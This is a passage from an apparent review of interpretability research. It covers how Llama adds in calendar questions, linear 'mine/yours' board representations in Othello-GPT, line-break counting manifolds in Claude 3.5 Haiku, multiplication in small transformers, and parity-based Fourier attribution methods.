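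To find where the addition happens, the researchers used *distributed alignment search*. Most interchange interventions require the analyst to choose which part of the activations to swap. This method learns the part from examples:

1. Choose a quantity that the model might represent, such as the starting month.
2. Take two prompts, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October". Swapping only the starting month should change the first answer from June to December.
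3. Keep the model's weights fixed and search for a few directions in activation space along which a swap has this effect.
4. Test the directions on pairs not used in the search.

If h is the first prompt's activation, h′ is the second's, and the columns of R are the k directions found, the swap replaces h with

h + RRᵀ(h′ − h).

Everything outside the k directions stays the same. The method does not assume that the directions contain waves, so it can locate a calculation before anyone chooses to describe it with Fourier waves.

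The researchers ran a separate search for each task, quantity and layer, always on the last token of the prompt. The results changed sharply at the MLP in layer 18. These are the shares of swaps that had the predicted effect there:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
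| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| a + b | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often after this MLP than before it. This suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs into a result in both calendar questions and ordinary sums. In ordinary sums, the two numbers were harder to separate even before the MLP.

The test scores may be slightly too high, because the test pairs were mostly new combinations of prompts already used in the search. Llama answered only 70 of the 98 weekday prompts correctly, and the 4,096 pairs for the search and the test came from those 70.

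Feucht and colleagues then looked for the circle using the method of Engels and colleagues. They found it in layer after layer on the word for the starting month or day. On the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although swapping the answer already worked after layer 18. They searched only the five leading principal components, so they could have missed a weaker circle.

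### Swapping months and sums

Swaps between tasks give better evidence, because rotation and ordinary addition would lead to different results. Three and fifteen both correspond to March, so a model that rotated around the circle would not need to distinguish them, whereas a model that added ordinary numbers would.

The researchers copied activations from a month question into an ordinary sum, replacing only the directions that represented the answer in either task. After a swap from "six months after August", Llama tended to answer 14 (6 + 8). Questions with the sums 3 and 15, which correspond to the same month, led to different numbers, and Llama never answered with a month. When the activations came from month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, it still gave the correct sum in 63% of interventions. One such question was "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. In many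 of these cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

Llama sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so waves with these periods have the same values at 14 and 114. The model needs other information to distinguish the two numbers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are always small.

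Swaps in the other direction also worked. Putting activations from 6 + 8 into a month question tended to make Llama answer February. At layer 18, the success rate was at least 40% in all three calendar tasks, and for months it was close to Llama's normal accuracy. Llama can therefore convert a sum into a month even when the sum comes from a plain arithmetic problem.

Weekdays fitted less neatly. The swaps worked best with Monday as 5 instead of 1, while a later steering experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers have no good explanation. One untested guess is that Llama treats the steered sums 0 to 6 as 10 to 16, which would make the two numberings agree, since waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 have the same values at numbers ten apart.

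### Steering with waves from ordinary sums

The swaps show that Llama represents the sum as an ordinary number, but they don't show whether it uses waves to do so. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on plain addition problems to read sine and cosine waves of a + b at every period up to 150. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20 stood out. The signal was strong but more diffuse at longer periods, from which the researchers selected 50 and 100.

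They then used these probes to change Llama's answers to calendar questions. For example, "Four months after March" has the sum 7, so setting the waves to their values for 6 should make Llama answer June instead of July. On average, this worked for months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes had been trained only on sums. This is much stronger evidence than a good probe score.

But the researchers had to make the new waves ten times as strong as the ones they replaced, which probably pushed the activations well outside their normal range. The results also varied by question: steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Feucht and colleagues conclude that the waves at layer 18 may not fully override what later layers compute.

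### Twenty-eight shared neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has more than 14,000 neurons. The researchers selected those whose output weights overlapped most with the directions that represent the answer, using a threshold chosen by eye. This gave 28 neurons for ordinary addition, which included all 16 selected for months, all 15 for weekdays and 25 of the 26 for hours.

The next table shows what happened on calendar questions with offsets of at most one cycle when the researchers set neurons in this MLP to zero.

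| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons left on | Only the 28 neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| a + b | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

These few neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the four tasks. Accuracy without them is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute. Keeping only the 28 neurons caused errors mainly when both numbers were large, so the selection may also have missed some neurons with long periods.

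The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the wave directions of its own period. One neuron with period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. Two others track whether the sum is odd or even. Switching off only those two shifted probability from the correct month to neighbouring months with the wrong parity.

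Llama's architecture also makes it easier to follow the multiplication step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In its gated MLPs, each neuron computes two weighted sums of the activations, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons had one weighted sum that depended mainly on the starting time and another that depended mainly on the offset. In ordinary addition, both weighted sums mixed the two numbers in all 28 neurons, so the multiplication is harder to follow.

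These neurons partly reconcile the two accounts of arithmetic. Individually, the odd and even neurons look like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But the outputs of the six neurons with period 5 add up to an arrow whose angle roughly matches the sum modulo 5. An analyst who looked at one neuron at a time would see rules and could easily miss this angle.

### The right frame with the wrong period

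Fourier analysis was the right choice for Llama's calendar questions, but the useful periods came from the way people write numbers rather than from the calendar. An analyst who looked only at the word "August" would find a circle of twelve months and might wrongly conclude that the model adds by rotating it. An analyst who looked only for a period of 12 where the addition takes place would find no circle and might abandon Fourier analysis.

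The month and weekday circles still have a role, since Engels and colleagues changed the answers by intervening on them. The circles may work as sets of separate labels rather than as continuous scales. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama's activations gradually round the weekday circle in an early layer. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. This pattern shrank when the researchers excluded the weekday words from the output, so part of it comes from the words themselves.

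Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues saw similar shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation about as much as the phrases about time did. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation halfway to the next day, Llama's prediction of the hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

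Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral 7B could still calculate by rotating its circles. They tested only questions that count forwards, not ones such as "four months before July". They also did not work out how Llama converts 14 to February. The circle of answers appears after the addition, on the last token in layers 22 to 25, so a period of 12 could still matter in that conversion.

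## Othello: how the choice of black and white hid a simple representation

In the calendar questions, researchers found a circle that Llama does not use for the addition. Research on the board game Othello had the opposite problem. A transformer trained on the game had a simple representation of the board, but the first researchers to look for it missed it because they labelled the discs by colour. People see an Othello board that way, but this network does not represent it that way.

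In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A move can therefore affect squares far away, and a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

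Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on such lists. Each token stood for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and the network learned to predict the next token. The data did not describe a board. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned which moves are legal rather than which are good. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, so the network had not just memorised games.

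### Probing for colours

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Some probes were linear and others had a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The table gives the range of their error rates across the eight layers.

| Probe | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% to 23.1% | 26.7% to 28.9% |
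| With a hidden layer | 1.7% to 11.3% | 25.4% to 26.4% |

The linear probes did even worse than these figures suggest. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time, so on average 47% of the squares are occupied. Discs never leave the board, so a linear probe can easily learn which squares are occupied. A probe that identified the occupied squares perfectly but guessed their colours would be wrong on half of them, or 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes had therefore learned almost nothing about colour.

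The nonlinear probes had learned a lot, but they failed on the untrained network, which suggests that they weren't working out the board from the moves by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

They also showed that the network uses this board representation. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe classified one square differently, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and predicted illegal ones, versus 2.68 without the edit. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

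### Mine and theirs

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains that a single neuron gave the clue to a simpler description. On black's turns, the neuron was active when square D1 was white and E2 was black. On white's turns, it was active when D1 was black and E2 was white. In both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move, so one rule about players can replace two about colours. The neuron also seemed to require that C0 was empty (the rows here start at 0). The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc placed on C0 would trap the one on D1. The neuron thus detects one way a move to C0 can be legal.

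Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. These were the best accuracies at any layer of the same network:

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
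| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the nonlinear colour probe at every layer. The baseline for an untrained network was about 35% accurate here but over 70% in the original study. The reason for this difference is unclear, but the comparison between labels does not depend on it.

### Why the colours defeated a linear probe

An uncaptured white disc belongs to the opponent on black's turns and to the player about to move on white's turns, so its ownership label changes at every move while its colour stays the same. Working out the colour from the ownership label also requires knowing whose turn it is. In the table, m is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 otherwise, and t is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's.

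| Turn | Owner of the disc | t | m | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | 1 | 1 | Black |
| Black | Opponent | 1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player about to move | −1 | 1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black |

The disc is black when m and t agree and white when they differ, a pattern known as *exclusive-or*. Suppose a linear probe computes the score αm + βt + γ and classifies the disc as black when it is positive. The scores for the two black rows are α + β + γ and −α − β + γ, which add up to 2γ. The scores for the two white rows also add up to 2γ. To classify all four rows correctly, γ must be positive for the black rows and negative for the white rows, so no choice of weights works.

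A linear rule could still get three of the four rows right. But researchers usually train probes to minimise the average loss, and if the four rows are equally common, this loss is lowest when α and β are both zero. The probe's output then doesn't depend on ownership or turn, so its colour prediction is only a guess. The resulting error rate of 23.5% is between Li and colleagues' best linear result, 20.4%, and the 25% that Nanda and colleagues measured for colour labels.

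A probe with one hidden layer can recover the colour. The sum m + t is 2 or −2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, so its absolute value gives the colour, and two ReLUs can compute it. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probes did something like this, reading ownership and turn from the network and combining them.

Separate linear probes for black's turns and white's turns support this explanation. Each was nearly perfect, and the direction for "black" on black's turns was almost exactly opposite to the direction for "black" on white's turns. A single colour probe has to use one direction for all turns, so the two opposite directions cancel.

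### Flipping a disc by adding a vector

Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board more simply, by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. They counted errors in the predicted moves as before.

| Edit | No change to the activations | Gradient descent | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

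Gradient descent did almost as well at flipping discs, even though it relied on a probe for colours. It could do so because each edit applies to a single game position, where the turn is fixed. On black's turn, making a black disc white is the same as giving it to the opponent. The original interventions therefore showed that the network uses information about the board, but could not show whether that information is about colours or owners.

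To test whether the network stores colours or owners, one could take the vector that turns a disc white on black's turn and add it on white's turn. The network would again treat the disc as white if it stored colours, but as the opponent's, and therefore black, if it stored owners. The reversed directions of the two separate probes suggest the second outcome, and Nanda and colleagues used the same vectors for both players' turns.

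### A false negative

The colour labels produced a false negative by hiding a linear representation, as the usual order of the numbers can in modular multiplication. In Othello, the more powerful nonlinear probe made the mistake harder to notice, because its success seemed to show that the labels were right and the representation was complicated. Without that result, the failure of the linear probes might have led researchers to question the labels. The untrained network was a sensible control, but it could only rule out a probe that works out the whole board from the moves, not one that adds a small final step to a board the network has already worked out.

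The main conclusion of Li and colleagues, that the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves, still held. They were wrong only about the form of the representation, but the error mattered because many interpretability methods are based on the assumption that networks represent features as directions. Before the new result, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

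Researchers could have inferred the better labels, "mine" and "yours", from the rules of Othello. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. Under these labels the two positions are identical, so a network needs only one rule where colours would require two. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense in hindsight, and call the episode an example of "projecting our preconceptions".

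They also doubt that there is always one natural description. Suppose a network calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. One could call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The choice is less arbitrary in Othello, because individual neurons respond to ownership and a single vector for ownership works on both players' turns.

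### How the network works out the board

A person would update the board after each move, but a transformer with eight layers cannot take 60 steps one after another. Nanda and colleagues found that some of the model's attention heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's. This pattern also fits the ownership labels.

Later research suggests that the network relies on many local rules rather than one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that is active when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", since the player who has just moved is now the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, because a move at A4 can flip discs only along a diagonal and none in the row. Other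 neurons presumably correct such errors.

To find more rules of this kind, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. The trees explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, counting from 0. The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but usually far from complete, so the network must have other ways of recognising legal moves.

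The Othello model may not always use the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, correct predictions of the legal moves often appeared in earlier layers than a fully correct board. Yet editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predicted moves, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit.

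None of this supports going back to describing the board by colour. The decision trees use ownership labels. Singh and colleagues also removed the probe's directions from the activations and trained a new probe, which was right only 33% of the time. They conclude that the network has no second copy of the board. But 33% is puzzlingly low, since always answering "empty" should do better. A linear ownership probe would also miss a copy stored as colours, because ownership is an exclusive-or of colour and turn. The poor results of the linear colour probes are better evidence against such a copy.

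### Other networks and further structure

The linear representation also appears in other networks. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a linear representation of the opponent's discs that influences the choice of move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models trained on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, also learned the layout of the board.

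*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) tested ownership probes on games with different rules, including one in which trapped discs disappear. The probes worked for every game. In networks trained on two games, vectors from ordinary Othello could edit the other game's board almost as well as that game's own vectors. But all these games treat the two players alike. A game with different rules for black and white would be a harder test of the ownership labels, because a network would have a reason to represent colours.

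A network can also treat identical boards differently, even when the board can be read from its activations. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicted a move after one sequence of moves but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not have this problem.

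Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, kept the ownership labels and looked for further structure. The usual probes have a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of 64 squares and three labels. The new probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It uses a linear map to convert the activations into a matrix B, and scores each combination as rᵀBf.

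With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 58% of the parameters of the separate probes. A standard compression of the separate probes to the same size reached only 85% accuracy. One of the two label dimensions separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. About 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours on the board, a higher share than in control experiments with random codes for the squares.

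Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents the board in this factored form. With 64 numbers per square, the new probe could reproduce any set of separate probes, so only the compressed version is informative. Edits made with either kind of probe also had almost no errors, so they are not evidence for one description over the other.

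## Counting characters and long multiplication: mathematical frames in harder tasks

In Othello, the rules suggested the right labels for the board, and researchers could compute the true board after every move. They have much less guidance with ordinary text. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed width. To keep lines within a limit of, say, 50 characters, the model has to compute the length of the current line, the limit, and the length of the next word from tokens without character counts.

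The researchers removed the line breaks from prose passages and rewrapped the text at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model usually predicted line breaks in the right places. In their main example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum." The word needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

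### A curve in six dimensions

A linear regression on the activations after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, even though the activations don't follow a straight line as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and within them the averages form a long, twisting curve. The regression works because a weighted sum of the curve's coordinates can increase almost linearly with the count, as it can with historical years.

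The same information appears in ten features from a sparse dictionary of 10 million. One is active when the line has about 35 to 55 characters, another when it has about 45 to 65, and features for higher counts cover wider ranges. Two or three are active at a time. Adding their vectors, weighted by how active they are, nearly reproduces the curve, with slight kinks at the features.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Putting them all on one line would take only one, but either the vectors for high counts would be very long or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts distinct.

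The model also uses this part of its activations. Removing the leading components of the count substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token should have been a line break. In the "aluminum" example, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, only within the six dimensions. This changed whether the model started a new line.

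### Ripples and what causes them

The vectors for nearby counts point in similar directions. As the counts move apart, the similarity falls below zero, rises above it again, and continues to oscillate. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing*, after the oscillations that follow a sharp peak in signal processing. In three dimensions it appears as ripples in the curve.

A circle of ten points shows how it arises. If every point has its own perpendicular vector, the similarity is 1 for a point with itself and 0 for any other pair. This takes ten dimensions and uses every frequency equally, like the spike in the seven-number example. Keeping only the constant and frequencies 1 and 2 leaves five dimensions and these similarities:

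| Steps apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

By the circulant argument, the best low-dimensional approximation of any such circle keeps the strongest Fourier components, and the missing ones leave ripples behind.

The ripples in Haiku also appear in the similarities between the full average activations, so PCA did not create them. But they are not proof of a Fourier basis. In a simulation, Gurnee and colleagues put 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, although nobody had specified waves.

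Fourier components fit Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most possible. The gap exists because the features widen as the count grows. Counts of 20 and 25 are easier to tell apart than 120 and 125, so similarity doesn't depend only on the difference between two counts.

### Comparing the count with the limit

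If a curve is built from waves, a single linear map can shift every point along it by the same amount, which isn't possible for an arbitrary rippled curve. The model needs such a map to detect that a line is nearly full.

The token for each line break carries the width of the line it ended, on a curve similar to the one for the count. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones by applying linear maps to their activations and taking an inner product. Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves are circles with a single frequency, and write i for the current count, k for the line width and w for the angle per character. If the head turns the count's circle by wε, the score is

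cos(w(i + ε − k)),

which is highest when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 5 and a width of 50, the peak comes at a count of 45. This is the same comparison that the modular addition transformer makes between a + b and each candidate answer. If the count and width each lay on a straight line through the origin, the score would be a multiple of i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the limit.

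Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, called *boundary heads*, that align each character count with a slightly larger line width. They trained probes for every count and every width, passed the probe vectors through a head's weights, and measured which pairs lined up. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed no such pattern.

One such head is not precise enough, because the first head's output is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of all three outputs traces a two-dimensional curve that separates the values the model needs to distinguish. After finding the first head, the researchers predicted the other two from the geometry, which is good evidence for their account.

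The last step compares the space remaining with the length of the next word. The model's late layers represent these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time. Some of its errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

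### Several descriptions of one object

The features, the curve and the Fourier components describe the same activations, but they helped with different parts of the work.

| Description | What it helped explain or test |
|---|---|
| Ten local features | Which quantities the model tracks, and which heads to examine |
| Six-dimensional subspace | Ablations and changes to the count |
| Curve | How heads build the count and shift it to meet the width |
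| 150 separate probes | What the weights of an individual head do |
| Fourier components | Why ripples appear, and why a linear map can shift every count at once |

The researchers first tried probes and interventions without the features, and made little progress because they had not thought to separate the count from the line width and did not expect the width to appear only on line-break tokens. The features showed them both things, but made the mechanism look more complicated than it is. A boundary head amounts to one shift on the curve, but describing it with features takes a table of interactions between many count features and many width features. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complication a "complexity tax".

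Geometry explained less about how the model computes the character count. Five heads in the first layer each multiply a number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Their summed output predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the next layer raises this to 0.97.

Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend instead to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. This led the researchers to predict that inserting "@@" would disrupt line breaking. Inserting it in the "aluminum" passage drew the heads' attention away and disrupted the predicted line break, which had a probability of 0.79 before. Most of the 180 two-character strings the researchers tried had only moderate effects, and the most disruptive were largely code symbols.

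T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in open models. Linear probes for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. In the stronger models, three principal components usually held about 95% of the variance, and the angle in the first two rose steadily with the count, with a period of about 155 characters. That period may simply reflect the test, because every line was wrapped at 150 characters and PCA can bend any smoothly changing sequence into an arc spanning its range. GPT-2 had a noisier arc with a period of 177, though it predicted fewer than 20% of the line breaks. Repeating the analysis with 80-character lines would show whether the period changes with line length. T-Tech did not intervene on the models, so the causal evidence comes only from Haiku.

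### Multiplying four-digit numbers

Multiplication can be hard for small transformers to learn, even though it has an exact formula. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. When trained only on questions and answers, it got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer network did no better. The same two-layer network reached 100% when its early training examples included written intermediate steps, which the researchers then removed a few tokens at a time until none remained.

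Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ is the units digit of the first number. Long multiplication computes the digit c_k of the answer in three steps:

1. Add up the products a_i b_j for which i + j = k.
2. Add the carry from the previous place to get the running sum t_k.
3. Write down the last digit of t_k as c_k and carry the rest.

For 12 × 34, the running sums are 2 × 4 = 8, then 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, then 1 × 3 + 1 (carried) = 4, which gives 408. In longer products, the middle digits depend on many pairs of digits far apart in the text. The network that failed learned the three rightmost digits and the leftmost one, but never the four in between.

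In the successful network, each first-layer head attends to one digit of each number and stores the result at an intermediate token. Second-layer heads then collect the stored results needed for each digit of the answer. Bai and colleagues describe the stored results as partial products, but a head that attends to two digits outputs approximately

αA + (1 − α)B,

where A and B are vectors for the two digits and α is the share of attention on the first. The set of all such sums is a *Minkowski sum*, which here consists of ten small copies of the digits' arrangement placed around a larger copy. A sum of this kind can identify which digits to multiply, but it is not their product. Something later has to do the multiplication, and Bai and colleagues do not explain how.

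In the final layer, the digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. One direction is a wave of period 2, and the other two are a sine and cosine of period 5. Since 10 = 2 × 5, parity and the remainder modulo 5 together determine a digit.

Bai and colleagues measured the fit with six functions: a constant, sines and cosines of periods 10 and 5, and the alternating wave. The median R² was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the last MLP's output weights and 0.99 for the final activations. Adding the remaining frequencies raised all three to 1, as a complete basis always would. The six functions alone would explain about 56% of the variance in random values on average. The scores for the weights and activations are not independent of the embedding score, because the researchers projected both onto the digit embeddings before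 fitting them.

These fits show that the digits are sparse in the Fourier basis, but Bai and colleagues did not remove or swap any Fourier components. Their analysis of the running sum led to a better training method. They attached a small linear regression to two second-layer heads and added its error in predicting t_k to the training loss. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without being shown intermediate steps. It developed similar attention patterns and a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

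*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that long multiplication is difficult for neural networks because the problem is written as a single row of tokens. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 parameters can do the multiplication. On this view, the most useful frame to choose is one for the input rather than the activations.

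Errors in larger models offer only indirect evidence of Fourier structure. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave 16,991 multiplication problems to five small language models. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. One would expect this if a wave of period 2 survived while other waves blurred. But the rates for Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B were at chance, and Bolton and colleagues did not examine any activations.

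### Networks as functions of on/off switches

Fourier analysis scales to large models more easily when it describes inputs and outputs instead of activations. Suppose a text has n words, and a researcher can keep or mask each one. The 2ⁿ settings form a group, in which combining two settings keeps exactly the words that one of them keeps and the other doesn't. Its irreps are *parity functions*, which equal 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of words kept from a chosen set T is even or odd. If f(S) is the model's output when it sees only the words in S, the Fourier coefficient for T is

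F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S∩T| f(S),

with the sum running over all settings S.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose, as an idealisation, that the sentiment score is 1 if the model sees both "never" and "fails" or neither, and −1 if it sees only one. The coefficient for the pair is then 1, and the coefficients for the single words are 0. A method that gives each word its own score would miss the interaction between the two words.

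Computing every coefficient is impossible for long texts, so SPEX relies on only a few being large. It chooses masks that add the coefficients together in groups, many of which contain only one large coefficient. Changing the masks in a planned way flips that coefficient's sign, and the pattern of flips identifies the set T, much as an error-correcting code recovers a garbled message. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, explaining a model's output on one 1,000-word text takes about 38,000 runs of the model. SPEX can fail if many coefficients are large.

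In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a set of words had a large coefficient, its subsets usually did too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the researchers trained them to imitate the model on masked inputs and calculated the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough for equally accurate explanations.

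The pattern that ProxySPEX exploits may come partly from the parity basis. A simple rule that applies only when three particular words are all present has eight parity coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three words. The analyst chooses the parity basis, and sparsity in that basis is not evidence that the model computes parities.

The switches can also be parts of the model. Butler and colleagues turned attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on and off, three layers at a time, and measured accuracy on history questions. When they used the coefficients to choose which heads to remove, the model lost less accuracy than with a method that scored each head separately. The coefficients show how heads jointly affect accuracy, but not what any head represents.

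Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, work more directly with the activations by recording each neuron in a layer as on or off. Most combinations never occur on real inputs, so they count only those that do. Among these, two neurons may always agree, and adding both to a set then leaves its parity unchanged. A large set can therefore have a high coefficient when a single neuron would give the same one. Their method filters out such redundant sets.

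They applied it to a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to classify emotions, and found sets of up to four neurons. Changing the neurons in at least one set altered the classification in 32.4% of 6,400 sentences, but that figure is hard to interpret without a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Changing a whole set had a different effect from changing single neurons in only 0.96% of cases, which is weak evidence that the sets matter as sets. Treating neurons as on or off also discards how active they are, which would erase most of a curve like Haiku's.

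All three methods describe influence on the output and need not match the model's internal coordinates. Kang and colleagues could apply SPEX to GPT-4o mini even though its activations are not public. Two networks that respond identically to every mask have identical coefficients, even if one adds angles and the other looks up answers in a table. Butler and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter before asking how the model computes with them.

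### What the small tasks supplied

Modular addition has a finite list of inputs, a known group and a formula for the right answer. Each of the harder tasks lacks at least one of these.

| | Addition modulo 113 | Four-digit multiplication | Line breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 12,769 | 81 million | No fixed limit |
| Group that covers the whole task | Yes | No | No |
| Formula for the right answer | Yes | Yes | Only if the next word is known |

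When a task has 12,769 inputs, researchers can run all of them after each ablation and measure its exact effect. Bai and colleagues trained on 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of the possible products, and tested on 1,000. For Haiku, researchers have to choose which texts to sample, so they may miss mechanisms that matter in other texts.

When a task has a known group structure, the group gives a complete list of candidate frequencies and a baseline for each. Character counts have no such list because they don't wrap around, and even a shift by one character is only an approximate symmetry because the features widen as the count grows. Gurnee and colleagues therefore had to use the data to choose how many dimensions to keep.

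The formula specifies what a complete explanation must produce, so for modular addition, researchers could replace neurons with formulas and measure the remaining error. The account of line breaking leaves out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, how it handles uncertainty in its count, and what it does with words that span several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also call the geometric approach "expensive in researcher time" and expect it to be harder for concepts that, unlike a count, have no obvious numerical scale.

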